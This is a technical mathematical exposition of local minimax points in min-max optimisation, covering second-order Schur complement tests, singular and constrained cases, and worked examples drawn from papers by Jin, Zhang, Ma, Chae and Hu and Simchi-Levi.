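When two distant replies together keep the min-player from improving, one remedy is to let the max-player randomise between them. In the cosine example, suppose the max-player tosses a fair coin between $\pi$ and $-\pi$. The $0.2xy$ terms cancel on average, so the expected score is 1 for every $x$ and the min-player cannot gain by moving. If the min-player chooses $x=0$, the score is $-\cos y$, which never exceeds 1, so the max-player cannot gain either. The pair is therefore a Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies, meaning strategies that may randomise. The same approach works for $y^2-2xy$ on the square, with a coin toss between $y=1$ and $y=-1$. Both equilibria include the $x$ that minimises $\varphi$, which the local minimax definition missed. The min-player does not have to randomise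 here, because both scores are linear in $x$.

Since Glicksberg's theorem covers any continuous score on compact sets, it might seem better to drop local definitions altogether. The obstacle is cost. Jin and colleagues' finite substitute for a randomised min-player is certain to come within $\varepsilon$ of the equilibrium value when it consists of $N$ copies of $x$, as long as

$$N\ \ge\ c\,d_2\Big(\frac{LD}{\varepsilon}\Big)^2\log\frac{LD}{\varepsilon}.$$

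Here $d_2$ is the number of variables the max-player controls, $L$ limits how fast the score can change, $D$ is the largest distance between two choices in either player's set, and $c$ is a constant. For a GAN whose discriminator has a million weights, the number of generators in the bound is proportional to a million, and the accuracy term multiplies it further. Fewer may be enough in practice, since the bound only guarantees that this many are sufficient.

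The $N$ copies must also be a global solution of the enlarged problem. Finding strategies for both players requires solving two such problems, one for each order of play. Local solutions were meant to avoid this kind of global search, which is NP-hard.

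## Testing a point with second derivatives

When the score is smooth and neither player has constraints, the derivatives at a single point usually settle whether it is a local minimax point. The conditions come from Jin and colleagues and amount to three checks, in this order:

1. Both gradients, $\nabla_x f$ and $\nabla_y f$, are zero.
2. $B$ is negative definite.
3. The Schur complement $S=A-CB^{-1}C^{\top}$ is positive definite.

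A point that passes all three tests is a strict local minimax point. A symmetric matrix $M$ is positive definite if $v^{\top}Mv>0$ for every nonzero vector $v$, or equivalently if all its eigenvalues are positive. It is negative definite if all its eigenvalues are negative, and "semidefinite" means that some eigenvalues may be zero. With one variable per player, $A$, $B$ and $C$ are ordinary numbers and $S=A-C^2/B$.

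The second check has to come before the third, because a positive $S$ is meaningful only if $B$ has the right sign. At the origin of $x^2+y^2$, $S=2$ but $B=2$ as well, so $y=0$ is the worst reply the max-player could make.

### Why both gradients must be zero

The max-player's gradient is zero because $y^*$ is a local maximum against $x^*$. The min-player's gradient takes more argument, since the max-player may respond to any move. Let the min-player move by a small $u$, and let $w$ be the best reply within the radius that the definition allows. At a local minimax point the score after both moves is at least the old one, so

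$$0\ \le\ \big[f(x^*+u,\,y^*+w)-f(x^*,\,y^*+w)\big]+\big[f(x^*,\,y^*+w)-f(x^*,y^*)\big].$$

The second bracket cannot be positive, because $y^*$ is a local maximum. So the first cannot be negative, and for small $u$ it is approximately $\nabla_x f(x^*,y^*+w)^{\top}u$. As $u$ shrinks in a fixed direction, the permitted radius goes to zero and so does $w$, which gives $\nabla_x f(x^*,y^*)^{\top}u\ge 0$. The same holds for $-u$, so $\nabla_x f(x^*,y^*)=0$.

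The argument works only when the reply is small, so it does not apply to global solutions, as the cosine example showed. Jin and colleagues' variant of that example is $-0.03x^2+0.2xy-\cos y$ on the same region. Its global minimax point $(0,-\pi)$ fails both the first and third checks, since $A=-0.06$, $B=-1$ and $C=0.2$ give $S=-0.02$.

### Where the Schur complement comes from

Near a stationary point, the score changes by approximately

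$$\tfrac12u^{\top}Au+u^{\top}Cw+\tfrac12w^{\top}Bw$$

when the min-player moves by $u$ and the max-player by $w$. For a given $u$, the slope of this expression in $w$ is $C^{\top}u+Bw$. Because $B$ is negative definite, the expression has a single peak in $w$, where that slope is zero:

$$w^*=-B^{-1}C^{\top}u.$$

With this reply the middle term becomes $-u^{\top}CB^{-1}C^{\top}u$ and the last term becomes half of that with the opposite sign. What remains is

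$$\tfrac12\,u^{\top}\big(A-CB^{-1}C^{\top}\big)u=\tfrac12\,u^{\top}Su.$$

So $S$ is the curvature of the score along the min-player's moves when the max-player gives its best reply to each one. If $S$ is positive in every direction, any small move by the min-player leads to a higher score after that reply.

In their proof that the three checks are sufficient, Jin and colleagues omit the minus sign from the reply. The condition they state is correct, and their proof of the necessary condition gives the reply with the right sign, but the error matters to anyone computing the reply itself. For $-x^2+5xy-y^2$, it turns the best reply, $y=5x/2$, into $y=-5x/2$, which lowers the score to $-19.75x^2$.

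The max-player does not need to reply perfectly. For any reply $w$, the change in the score is approximately

$$\tfrac12u^{\top}Su+\tfrac12(w-w^*)^{\top}B\,(w-w^*).$$

The second term is never positive, and its size is how much the max-player loses by not playing its best reply. As long as that loss is smaller than the first term, the min-player still ends up worse off than before it moved.

The best reply is at most $\|B^{-1}C^{\top}\|$ times as long as the min-player's move, so the radius function can be a fixed multiple of $\delta$. Every strict local minimax point is therefore calm, as Ma and colleagues observe.

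The local Nash test has the same first two checks but requires $A$, rather than $S$, to be positive definite. The difference $S - A = -CB^{-1}C^{\top}$ has no negative eigenvalues when $B$ is negative definite. So every point that passes the Nash test passes the minimax test, and the two tests are the same when $C=0$.

### What a zero eigenvalue leaves open

The three checks are sufficient, but a local minimax point need not pass them all. When $B$ is negative definite, the necessary condition is only that $S$ has no negative eigenvalue. If $S$ has one, the min-player can move along its eigenvector and lower the score even against the best small reply. If all the eigenvalues are positive, the max-player gains at least a fixed multiple of $\|u\|^2$, which outweighs the higher-order terms that the approximation leaves out. If the smallest eigenvalue is zero, whether the point is local minimax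 depends on those higher-order terms.

At the origin, the functions

$$-(x-y)^2,\qquad -(x-y)^2+x^4,\qquad -(x-y)^2+x^3$$

all have $A=B=-2$ and $C=2$, and so $S=0$. The max-player's best reply in each is $y=x$, which leaves $0$, $x^4$ and $x^3$. The origin is a local minimax point of the first two. It is not one of the third, where the min-player gains by moving left. The solutions of the sine game also have $S=0$.

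| What the derivatives show | Verdict |
|---|---|
| A gradient is not zero | Not a local minimax point |
| $B$ has a positive eigenvalue | Not a local minimax point |
| $B$ negative definite, $S$ has a negative eigenvalue | Not a local minimax point |
| $B$ negative definite, $S$ positive definite | Strict local minimax point |
| $B$ negative definite, $S$ has a zero eigenvalue but no negative one | Undecided |
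| $B$ has a zero eigenvalue but no positive one | Undecided |

The case in the fifth row is rarer than it may look. Let $H$ be the full matrix of second derivatives, with blocks $A$, $C$, $C^{\top}$ and $B$. Its determinant is $\det B\cdot\det S$, so when $B$ is invertible, $S$ can have a zero eigenvalue only if $H$ is singular. The necessary and sufficient conditions therefore coincide when $H$ is nonsingular and $B$ is invertible.

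That guarantee no longer holds when $B$ is singular. Hu and Simchi-Levi point out that a stationary point can then meet refined necessary conditions, with a nonsingular $H$, even though $y^*$ is not a local maximum. So an algorithm proved to converge to points that meet necessary conditions may still stop at a point that is not a solution.

Singular $B$ also caused the error in the 2019 version of Jin and colleagues' necessary condition, which covered that case by replacing $B^{-1}$ with a generalised inverse. Zhang, Poupart and Yu give a counterexample in *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex-Non-Concave Min-Max Optimization* (2020), an earlier version of their paper on smooth games. At the origin of $-x^2+xy^3$, both $B$ and $C$ are zero and $A=-2$, so the 2019 condition rejects the point. But the max-player can answer any small $x$ with $y=\pm\varepsilon$, matching the sign of $x$, which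 makes the score $\varepsilon^3|x|-x^2$. This is at least zero whenever $|x|\le\varepsilon^3$, so the origin is a local minimax point. The final version of the condition on $S$ covers only negative definite $B$.

### Four functions

Each of these functions has a stationary point at the origin. The last column shows the result of the mirror-image test, for a game in which the max-player moves first. That test requires $A>0$ and $B-C^2/A<0$.

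| Function | $A$ | $B$ | $C$ | $S$ | Local Nash equilibrium | Local minimax point | Solution if the max-player moves first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x^2-y^2$ | 2 | −2 | 0 | 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| $-x^2+5xy-y^2$ | −2 | −2 | 5 | 10.5 | No | Yes | No |
| $-x^2+xy-y^2$ | −2 | −2 | 1 | −1.5 | No | No | No |
| $x^2+5xy+y^2$ | 2 | 2 | 5 | −10.5 | No | No | Yes |

The function $x^2-y^2$ has no term containing both $x$ and $y$, so one player's move does not change the other's best move, and the order of play does not matter.

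The second and third functions differ only in the strength of the coupling. In both, the origin is a maximum in $x$, so the min-player could lower the score by moving if $y$ stayed fixed. With $C=5$, the max-player's reply more than cancels this gain. With $C=1$, the best reply is $y=x/2$ and the score still falls to $-0.75x^2$, so the min-player gains by moving. For a general coefficient $c$ in $-x^2+cxy-y^2$, the Schur complement is $c^2/2-2$, so the origin is a strict local minimax point when $|c|>2$. At $c=2$ the function is $-(x-y)^2$, which is one of the undecided cases above.

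For $ax^2+cxy+by^2$ with $a$ and $b$ negative, the condition for a global minimax point is $c^2\ge 4ab$, because the second derivatives in $x$ and $y$ are $2a$ and $2b$. These factors of two are easy to miss, and Zhang and colleagues print the condition as $c^2\ge ab$. The function $-x^2+xy-y^2$ satisfies their inequality but has no global minimax point.

The fourth function fails the second check because $y=0$ is a minimum for the max-player. If the max-player moves first, however, the min-player's best answer to any $y$ is $x=-5y/2$, which makes the score $-5.25y^2$, so the max-player's best choice is $y=0$.

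The verdicts do not depend on the units. The version of the second function with $y$ in smaller units, $-x^2+xy/2-y^2/100$, has $B=-0.02$ and $C=0.5$, so

$$S=-2+\frac{0.25}{0.02}=10.5,$$

exactly as before. Changing the units of $x$ would change the size of $S$ but never its sign.

Counting the positive and negative eigenvalues of $H$ detects saddles in the minimisation sense, but it cannot replace the test. The first, second and fourth functions all have such a saddle, with eigenvalues $2$ and $-2$, $3$ and $-7$, and $7$ and $-3$ respectively. Yet the second function's saddle is a solution only when the min-player moves first, and the fourth's only when the max-player does. The count can still rule points out, because at a strict local minimax point $H$ has exactly as many negative eigenvalues as the max-player has variables and as many positive ones as the min-player has. The third function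 fails this count, because its eigenvalues are $-1$ and $-3$.

### Several variables

With more variables, the max-player may be able to respond to only some of the min-player's moves. A move $u$ changes the max-player's slope by $C^{\top}u$. If $C^{\top}u=0$, the max-player has nothing to respond to, at least to second order, so $u^{\top}Su=u^{\top}Au$ and $A$ itself has to be positive along $u$.

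This limits how many directions of negative curvature $A$ can have. Suppose there are $k$ independent directions in which $A$ has a negative or zero eigenvalue, and let $r$ be the rank of $C$. With $n$ variables for the min-player, the moves with $C^{\top}u=0$ form a space of dimension $n-r$. If $k>r$, the two spaces have dimensions adding up to more than $n$, so they share a nonzero $u$. For that $u$,

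$$u^{\top}Su=u^{\top}Au\le 0,$$

so $S$ is not positive definite. At a strict local minimax point, $A$ therefore has at most $\operatorname{rank}(C)$ negative directions. The rank cannot exceed the number of variables either player has. If the min-player controls a million variables and the max-player a thousand, at most a thousand directions of $A$ can curve downwards.

Take two variables for the min-player and one for the max-player:

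$$f=-x_1^2-x_2^2+5x_1y+5x_2y-y^2.$$

Along either $x_1$ or $x_2$ alone, this is the function $-x^2+5xy-y^2$ again, with a Schur complement of $10.5$. But the full matrix is

$$S=\begin{pmatrix}10.5&12.5\\12.5&10.5\end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues $23$ and $-2$. If the min-player raises $x_1$ and $x_2$ together by $t$, the max-player replies with $y=5t$ and the score rises to $23t^2$. If it raises $x_1$ by $t$ and lowers $x_2$ by $t$, the two coupling terms cancel. The score is then $-2t^2-y^2$, and no reply brings it back to zero. The origin is not a local minimax point, although it passes when one checks the variables one at a time. The rank bound shows this without computing $S$, since $A$ has two negative directions and $C$ has rank 1.

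Meeting the bound is not enough, because the coupling also has to be strong enough in each direction. In

$$-x_1^2+5x_1y_1-y_1^2\;-\;x_2^2+x_2y_2-y_2^2,$$

$C$ has rank 2, but $S$ is diagonal with entries $10.5$ and $-1.5$. The coupling makes up for the downward curvature in $x_1$ but not in $x_2$, and one negative entry is enough to show that the point is not local minimax.

A point can also combine directions that belong to opposite orders of play. Jin and colleagues construct a score with two variables for each player, which in its simplest form is

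$$x_1^2+2x_1y_1+\tfrac12y_1^2\;-\;\tfrac12x_2^2+2x_2y_2-y_2^2.$$

The first pair of variables has $B=1$, so it is a solution only if the max-player moves first. The second has $A=-1$, $B=-2$ and $C=2$, which gives $S=1$, so it is a solution only if the min-player moves first. The combined point is not a solution for either order. The matrix $H$ has two positive and two negative eigenvalues, as it would at a strict local minimax point, so counting eigenvalues does not rule the point out.

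In small problems, computing every eigenvalue of $B$ and $S$ is quick. In a large network the matrices are too big to store, so the signs of the eigenvalues have to be computed indirectly.

### What holds only for quadratic scores

The second-order approximation treats the score as a quadratic, but Zhang and colleagues show that several properties of quadratics on the whole space do not carry over to other functions.

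A quadratic has the same second derivatives everywhere, so the test gives the same result at every stationary point. It also has no higher-order terms, so when $B$ is negative definite, the necessary condition is also sufficient. A stationary point is then a local minimax point exactly when $S$ has no negative eigenvalue. Zhang and colleagues sort all unconstrained quadratic scores into five types, and the four functions above fall into three of them.

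| Type of quadratic score | Example |
|---|---|
| No stationary point | $x-y^2$ |
| Stationary points, but no local robust point | $-x^2+xy-y^2$ |
| Local robust points, but no local or global minimax point | $x^2+5xy+y^2$ |
| The local robust, local minimax and global minimax points are the same | $x^2-y^2$ and $-x^2+5xy-y^2$ |
| The local robust and local minimax points are the same, and there are further global minimax points | $xy$ |

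As with $x^3y$, every point $(0,y)$ is a global minimax point of $xy$, but here only the origin is stationary.

A quadratic has a local minimax point exactly when it has a global one, but for other functions neither implies the other. The score $x^3-x-y^2$ has a local minimax point at $(1/\sqrt3,\,0)$, where $A=2\sqrt3$, $B=-2$ and $C=0$. It has no global one, because the min-player can lower the score without limit by making $x$ very negative. Its other stationary point, at $x=-1/\sqrt3$, has $A=-2\sqrt3$ and fails the test, whereas the stationary points of a quadratic either all pass or all fail.

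In the opposite direction, consider

$$f(x,y)=-\tfrac14y^4+\tfrac12y^2-xy.$$

At $x=0$ the max-player's best replies are $y=1$ and $y=-1$, and both give $1/4$. For any other $x$, one of the two gives more than $1/4$, so $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$ are the global minimax points (Zhang and colleagues print them with the coordinates swapped). The only stationary point is the origin, and $B=1$ there, so the function has no local minimax point. Unlike the earlier example, $y^2-2xy$, this function has a global solution without being restricted to a bounded square.

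Quadratics also hide part of the difference between the orders of play. If a quadratic has a global solution for each order, it has a saddle point, even when it is not known in advance to be convex in $x$ and concave in $y$. The function

$$\tfrac14x^4-\tfrac12x^2+xy$$

has solutions for both orders and no saddle point. When the min-player moves first, it must choose $x=0$ to stop the max-player from raising the score without limit, and the value is 0. When the max-player moves first, it chooses $y=0$, the min-player answers with $x=1$ or $x=-1$, and the value is $-1/4$. The local version of the property fails too. Zhang and colleagues join two separate bumps into one function that has a local minimax point on the first and a local maximin point on the second. A numerical search of the two regions found no local Nash equilibrium in either.

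## Points the second-derivative test cannot decide

The second-derivative test needs an invertible $B$ and players who are free to move in every direction. Machine learning problems often don't meet these conditions. An overparameterised discriminator has more weights than it needs, so some combinations of weights can change without affecting the score, and each one gives $B$ a zero eigenvalue. Chae, Kim and Kim (2023), in *Two-Timescale Extragradient for Finding Local Minimax Points*, cite overparameterised training as a reason not to ignore points where $B$ is singular. When the max-player chooses how much weight to put on each category of data, the score is linear in $y$, so $B$ is zero everywhere. In adversarial training, perturbations have to stay within a bound, and the worst ones often reach it, so the max-player cannot move freely there.

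Local minimax points can still exist in these cases. Sometimes the quickest way to recognise one is to write down the max-player's reply.

### Two examples with no curvature in y

At the origin of $xy$, $A=B=0$ and $C=1$, so the Schur complement would require dividing by zero. When $x=0$, the score is 0 for every $y$, so $y=0$ is a local maximum, tied with every other reply. When $y=0$, the score is also 0 for every $x$. Neither player can improve the score by moving alone, so the origin is a local Nash equilibrium and therefore a local minimax point.

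The function $-x^2+2xy$, an example from Hu and Simchi-Levi, does need a reply. If $y$ stays at 0, the min-player gains by moving either way. The max-player can answer with $y=x/2$, which gives

$$-x^2+2x\cdot\tfrac{x}{2}=0,$$

so half the min-player's move is enough to restore the score. Copying the whole move gives $x^2$. The origin is a local minimax point, although it is not a local Nash equilibrium.

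This function also comes up when a developer trains against the worse of two categories. If the losses are $x-x^2$ and $-x-x^2$, and the max-player puts weight $\tfrac12+y$ on the first category and $\tfrac12-y$ on the second, the weighted loss is $-x^2+2xy$. The worse of the two losses is $|x|-x^2$, which has a local minimum at $x=0$, so a local method should find the origin.

### Calm local minimax points

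In both examples the reply is no longer than a fixed multiple of the move. Ma and colleagues call a local minimax point calm when its radius function can satisfy $h(\delta)\le\kappa\delta$ for some constant $\kappa$ and all small $\delta$. They show that one can then drop $h$ from the definition and write

$$f(x^*,y)\ \le\ f(x^*,y^*)\ \le\ \max_{\|y'-y^*\|\le\kappa\delta} f(x,y')$$

for all $x$ and $y$ within $\delta$ of $x^*$ and $y^*$. For $-x^2+2xy$, $\kappa=1/2$ works. Every local Nash equilibrium is calm, since it needs no reply.

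Their example of a local minimax point that is not calm is the origin of

$$-x^2+2xy^3-y^6=-(x-y^3)^2.$$

The max-player's best reply to $x$ is $y=x^{1/3}$, which brings the score back to 0. So the definition holds with $h(\delta)=\delta^{1/3}$, and the origin is also a global minimax point. But when $x$ is small, the max-player has to move much farther than the min-player did. Undoing a move of 0.001 takes a move 100 times as long, and undoing a move of one millionth takes one 10,000 times as long. If the max-player can move only a distance $\kappa\delta$, then $y^3$ is at most $\kappa^3\delta^3$, which is less than $\delta$ for small enough $\delta$, however large $\kappa$ is. The min-player then gains by moving the full distance $\delta$.

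The other points on the curve $x=y^3$ are solutions too, and they are calm, because the cube root has a finite slope everywhere except at 0. Calmness also depends on the coordinates used for the max-player's variable. Substituting $z=y^3$ turns the function into $-(x-z)^2$, for which the origin is calm with $\kappa=1$. A change of coordinates always preserves calmness if it and its inverse are both smooth, but the inverse of $y^3$ has infinite slope at 0.

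Without constraints, the two notions coincide whenever $B$ is negative definite. To see why, suppose the max-player's reply $w$ were far longer than the min-player's move $u$. In the approximation

$$\tfrac12u^{\top}Au+u^{\top}Cw+\tfrac12w^{\top}Bw,$$

the last term would then outweigh the other two, and it is negative. The long reply would leave the max-player below the old score, so any reply that restores the score has to be in proportion to the move. When $B$ has a zero eigenvalue, a long reply in that direction costs nothing to second order, and this argument fails.

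### A necessary condition for singular B

Chae and colleagues extended the condition on the Schur complement to singular $B$. Their version uses the pseudo-inverse $B^{\dagger}$, which inverts the nonzero eigenvalues of $B$ and leaves the zero ones at zero. At every local minimax point $B$ has no positive eigenvalue. If the point is also calm, then

$$u^{\top}\big(A-CB^{\dagger}C^{\top}\big)u\ \ge\ 0\qquad\text{for every } u \text{ such that } C^{\top}u \text{ is in the range of } B.$$

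The range of $B$ is the set of all vectors of the form $Bw$. Since $B$ is symmetric, these are the vectors perpendicular to its flat directions, the vectors $w$ with $Bw=0$.

The restriction on $u$ excludes moves that need no check. A move $u$ gives the max-player a slope $C^{\top}u$. If this slope has a component along a flat direction, the max-player can follow it and gain in proportion to the distance it goes, with no curvature to limit the gain. By moving a large enough fixed multiple of $\|u\|$, it can outweigh any loss from $A$. For the remaining moves, the max-player gains nothing from the flat directions to second order. Its best reply is $w=-B^{\dagger}C^{\top}u$, and substituting this gives the Schur complement.

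Dropping the restriction gives wrong answers. The function

$$-x_1^2+2x_1y_1\;-\;x_2^2+5x_2y_2-y_2^2$$

is the sum of two functions whose origins are local minimax points, so its own origin is one too. Here $A-CB^{\dagger}C^{\top}$ is diagonal with entries $-2$ and $10.5$, and the $-2$ would reject the point. But $x_1$ tilts the flat direction $y_1$, so the condition applies only to moves in $x_2$, where the entry is $10.5$.

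For calculation, Chae and colleagues collect the moves that need checking into a matrix $U$, whose columns are an orthonormal basis for them, and test whether

$$S_{\text{res}}=U^{\top}\big(A-CB^{\dagger}C^{\top}\big)U$$

has a negative eigenvalue. They call this the restricted Schur complement. When $B$ is invertible, every move needs checking and $S_{\text{res}}$ is the ordinary Schur complement. For $xy$ and $-x^2+2xy$, no nonzero move needs checking, the matrix is empty, and the condition holds automatically.

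Ma and colleagues reached an equivalent condition in a different way. It requires that, for each move $u$, some $w$ of any length makes the quadratic approximation above at least 0. This version avoids the pseudo-inverse and is convenient to check by hand, but the matrix form is easier to compute.

The condition needs calmness because the quadratic approximation ignores terms of third order and higher. When the reply is at most $\kappa\|u\|$, these terms are negligible beside $\|u\|^2$. When the reply can be as long as $\|u\|^{1/3}$, a term such as $uw^3$ can be as large as $u^2$. At the origin of $-(x-y^3)^2$, $B=C=0$ and $A=-2$, so the condition must hold for every move and fails for all of them, although the point is local minimax. The condition fails in the same way at the origin of $-x^2+xy^3$, which is not calm either. Zhang and colleagues used this function as a counterexample to the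 2019 version of Jin and colleagues' condition. A negative eigenvalue of $S_{\text{res}}$ therefore proves that a point is not a calm local minimax point, but the point may still be a local minimax point that is not calm.

### A point that passes and is not a solution

Meeting the refined condition is not enough. In November 2026 Hu and Simchi-Levi tested training methods on

$$f(x,y)=\frac{x^2}{2}+xy+p(y),\qquad p(y)=0.02\,\big(1-\cos 10y\big)^2.$$

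At the origin both gradients are zero, $A=C=1$ and $B=0$. As with $xy$, no move needs checking, so the origin passes the test. But near zero $p(y)$ is approximately $50y^4$, so with $x=0$ the score rises as $y$ moves away from 0 in either direction. The max-player is therefore at a local minimum, and the left-hand inequality of the definition fails. A reply of $y=0.01$ gains only about 0.0000005, which could easily go undetected in a noisy evaluation. The true solutions, at about $(-0.277,\,0.277)$ and $(0.277,\,-0.277)$, have $B\approx-6.7$ and $S\approx1.15$, so they are strict local minimax points.

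Second derivatives cannot reveal this failure, because the first nonzero derivative of $p$ at 0 is the fourth, so one has to check separately that $y^*$ is a local maximum. Hu and Simchi-Levi prove that this is the only additional check needed when the full matrix $H$ is nonsingular. In that case, if $(x^*,y^*)$ is stationary and $y^*$ is a local maximum of $f(x^*,\cdot)$, then the point is a calm local minimax point exactly when $S_{\text{res}}$ is positive definite, where an empty $S_{\text{res}}$ counts as positive definite.

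The proof constructs the max-player's reply. If $H$ is nonsingular, some move by the min-player tilts each flat direction of $B$, since otherwise that direction would give $H$ a zero eigenvalue. The max-player uses its usual best reply in the curved directions and a sufficiently large multiple of the tilt in the flat directions. The score then rises at least in proportion to $\|u\|^2$, which outweighs the higher-order terms.

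So if $B$ is singular but has no positive eigenvalue, we still need to look for a better reply near $y^*$, especially along the flat directions, using higher derivatives or comparing values of $f$. We also need to compute $S_{\text{res}}$. If $H$ is nonsingular, the two results together determine whether the point is a calm local minimax point.

The table applies these checks to the origin of six functions, all with $B=0$.

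| Function | Is $H$ nonsingular? | Refined condition | Is $y=0$ a local maximum when $x=0$? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $xy$ | Yes | Holds, nothing to check | Yes | Calm local minimax |
| $-x^2+2xy$ | Yes | Holds, nothing to check | Yes | Calm local minimax |
| $x^2/2+xy+p(y)$ | Yes | Holds, nothing to check | No | Not local minimax |
| $-x^4+4x^2y^2-y^4$ | No | Holds, $S_{\text{res}}=0$ | Yes | Calm local minimax |
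| $-x^4-y^4$ | No | Holds, $S_{\text{res}}=0$ | Yes | Not local minimax |
| $-x^2+2xy^3-y^6$ | No | Fails, $S_{\text{res}}=-2$ | Yes | Local minimax, not calm |

All second derivatives of the fourth and fifth functions are zero at the origin, but the origin is a local minimax point only of the fourth. In the fourth, the max-player can reply to $x$ with $y=\sqrt2\,x$, which raises the score to $3x^4$. In the fifth, the max-player can do no better than $y=0$, which leaves the score at $-x^4$, so the min-player gains by moving away from the origin.

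Redundant weights make $H$ singular, so an overparameterised max-player usually falls outside Hu and Simchi-Levi's result. An example from Chae and colleagues shows the pattern on a small scale:

$$\tfrac12x_1^2-\tfrac12y_1^2-\tfrac12y_3^2+x_2y_2+y_1y_3=\tfrac12x_1^2-\tfrac12(y_1-y_3)^2+x_2y_2.$$

The objective depends on $y_1$ and $y_3$ only through their difference, so the local minimax points form a line, with $y_1=y_3=t$ for any $t$ and everything else zero. Replacing $y_1-y_3$ with a single variable $z$ removes this redundancy, though such a simple substitution is seldom possible in a real network. In the new variables, $H$ is nonsingular, $S_{\text{res}}=1$, and the origin is a calm local minimax point.

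### Should replies in flat directions count?

In a companion paper, *Is There a First-Order Method that Only Converges to Local Minimax Optima?*, Chae, Kim and Kim (2023) question whether the origin should count as a solution for functions like $-x^2+2xy$, with $y$ limited to $[-1,1]$. The value function is then $2|x|-x^2$, which is negative once $|x|>2$, so the origin is not a global minimax point if the min-player can move that far. They think it reasonable to expect that a quadratic score without a global minimax point has no local one either.

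They propose local restricted minimax points as an alternative, in which the max-player can reply only in the range of $B$. At any such point, $A-CB^{\dagger}C^{\top}$ has no negative eigenvalue, and this requires neither a restriction on $u$ nor calmness. The origin of $-x^2+2xy$ no longer qualifies, because the max-player cannot reply when $B=0$.

The objection is weaker than it looks. The function $2|x|-x^2$ has a local minimum at 0 that is not global, but such minima are common in minimisation and this is no reason to discard the point. If $y$ has no limits, the origin is a global minimax point, since the max-player can make the score arbitrarily large for any other $x$. The alternative also rejects good solutions. Ma and colleagues show that the origin is the only global minimax point of $-x^4+4x^2y^2-y^4$. Because $B=0$ there, the alternative again rules out every reply, and the min-player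 appears to gain $x^4$ by moving.

### Players on the edge of their sets

A player on the edge of its set can move only in some directions, called its tangent directions, which include those along the edge. Its gradient therefore need not be zero at a solution. Ma and colleagues show that at a calm local minimax point, the score does not fall to first order along any tangent direction of the min-player or rise to first order along any tangent direction of the max-player. At an interior point every direction is tangent, so this condition reduces to both gradients being zero. If the score strictly rises to first order along every tangent direction of the min-player and strictly falls to first order along every tangent direction of the max-player, the point is a local Nash equilibrium, and no second derivatives are needed.

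The cosine example, $0.2xy-\cos y$ on $-1\le x\le1$, has a solution of this kind in $x$, near $(-1,\,2.94)$. The slope in $x$ there is $0.2\times2.94\approx0.59$, so the min-player could lower the score only by moving left, which the boundary at $x=-1$ prevents.

Multipliers turn this rule into equations. Describe the min-player's set by inequalities $r_i(x)\le0$ and the max-player's by $s_j(y)\le0$. Then there are numbers $\alpha_i\ge0$ and $\beta_j\ge0$ such that

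$$\nabla_xf+\sum_i\alpha_i\nabla r_i=0,\qquad \nabla_yf-\sum_j\beta_j\nabla s_j=0,$$

and the multiplier of any constraint that the point does not touch is zero. The equations say that the edges push back exactly as hard as the slopes push outwards. In the cosine example, the left edge has a multiplier of about 0.59, which is the rate at which the score would fall if that edge moved outwards. Multipliers exist when the constraints satisfy a mild regularity condition, which linear constraints always do.

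Second derivatives matter only along critical directions, the tangent directions along which the slope is zero. In the others the first-order change decides. The curvature to test is that of the Lagrangian,

$$L=f+\sum_i\alpha_ir_i(x)-\sum_j\beta_js_j(y),$$

which includes the curvature of the edges. When the multipliers are unique, a point that satisfies the equations above is a calm local minimax point if two things hold:

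- $L$ curves downwards along every nonzero critical direction of the max-player.
- For every nonzero critical move $u$ of the min-player, the max-player has a critical reply $w$ such that $L$ curves upwards along $(u,w)$.

Weakening the first condition to "does not curve upwards" and the second to "does not curve downwards" makes both necessary at calm points. The original first condition alone also guarantees that a local minimax point is calm, as negative definite $B$ does in the unconstrained case.

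Constraints can therefore settle a case that $B$ leaves open. Suppose the score is linear in $y$, with a nonzero slope $g$, and $y$ must stay in a disc of radius 1. $B$ is zero, but the best reply is on the edge, in the direction of $g$, and the score falls along the edge on either side because the edge curves. The multiplier is $\|g\|/2$, and $L$ has curvature $-\|g\|$ along the edge, so the first condition holds. In a box, the best reply is a corner if every component of $g$ is nonzero, and there are no critical directions to test. Adversarial training uses both shapes as bounds on perturbations.

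A boundary can also rule out the replies that make a point a local solution. The origin of $-x^2+5xy-y^2$ is a strict local minimax point without constraints, but adding the constraint $y\ge0$ changes this. The max-player still has good replies when $x$ moves right, but when $x$ moves left its best unconstrained reply is negative. Its best allowed reply is then 0, which leaves the score at $-x^2$, so the origin is no longer a solution. The Schur complement is 10.5 in both problems, so it cannot distinguish them. The condition above can, because it includes only replies that the max-player can make.

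Ma and colleagues were improving on two earlier sets of conditions. Dai and Zhang had published second-order conditions for smooth constrained problems in 2020, with a Schur complement built from the Lagrangian. Ma and colleagues obtain the same conditions under weaker assumptions, and their own necessary condition is stronger because it respects the limits on the reply. Jiang and Chen treated scores with kinks on convex sets in 2022. Their second-order condition examines only moves along which the min-player's slope stays at zero for every nearby $y$, and there may be none. One example is

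$$-y^2+xy+x^3+x^4$$

at the stationary point $(-\tfrac14,-\tfrac18)$. Their condition has nothing to test and cannot reject the point, whereas the Schur complement is $-\tfrac14$ and does.

### Training against the worst category

In fair classification, the max-player weights the categories of data, and the problem has both an edge and $B=0$. The min-player's equation means that, at a solution, the average of the categories' loss gradients, using the max-player's weights, is zero.

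Suppose the two categories of Ma and colleagues have losses $x-x^3$ and $-x^3$, with weight $y$ on the first. At $x=0$ both losses are 0, so every weight gives the max-player the same value. The loss gradients there are 1 and 0, and their weighted average is $y$, so only $y=0$ gives a solution.

At $(0,0)$ the score $-x^3+xy$ has $A=B=0$ and $C=1$, and the max-player can only increase $y$. When the min-player moves right, increasing $y$ raises the score by a second-order amount. When the min-player moves left, increasing $y$ would lower the score, so the max-player stays at $y=0$ and the second-order change is zero. The necessary conditions hold but the sufficient ones do not, so the test is inconclusive.

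The earlier argument from the definition shows that the point is a local minimax point. It is also calm, because a weight of $x^2$ on the first category is enough to undo a move to the right, and this reply is much smaller than the move.

The test fails here because two categories tie for the worst loss, which often happens when a developer minimises the worst loss. Shifting weight between the tied categories doesn't change the objective at $x^*$, so the max-player has a critical direction with no curvature, and the sufficient condition cannot hold. When a single category is strictly the worst, the max-player puts all its weight on that category, and the point is a solution if $x^*$ is a strict local minimum of that category's loss.

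### When the min-player changes the max-player's options

Dai and Zhang's definition already covered problems in which the set of replies, $Y(x)$, depends on $x$. Their conditions assume that the inner problem has a unique set of multipliers and a best reply that varies smoothly with $x$. In October 2025 Ma and Ye proved that every local minimax point is calm under these assumptions, so the earlier conditions applied only to calm points. Ma and Ye's conditions allow several sets of multipliers and a best reply that need not vary smoothly.

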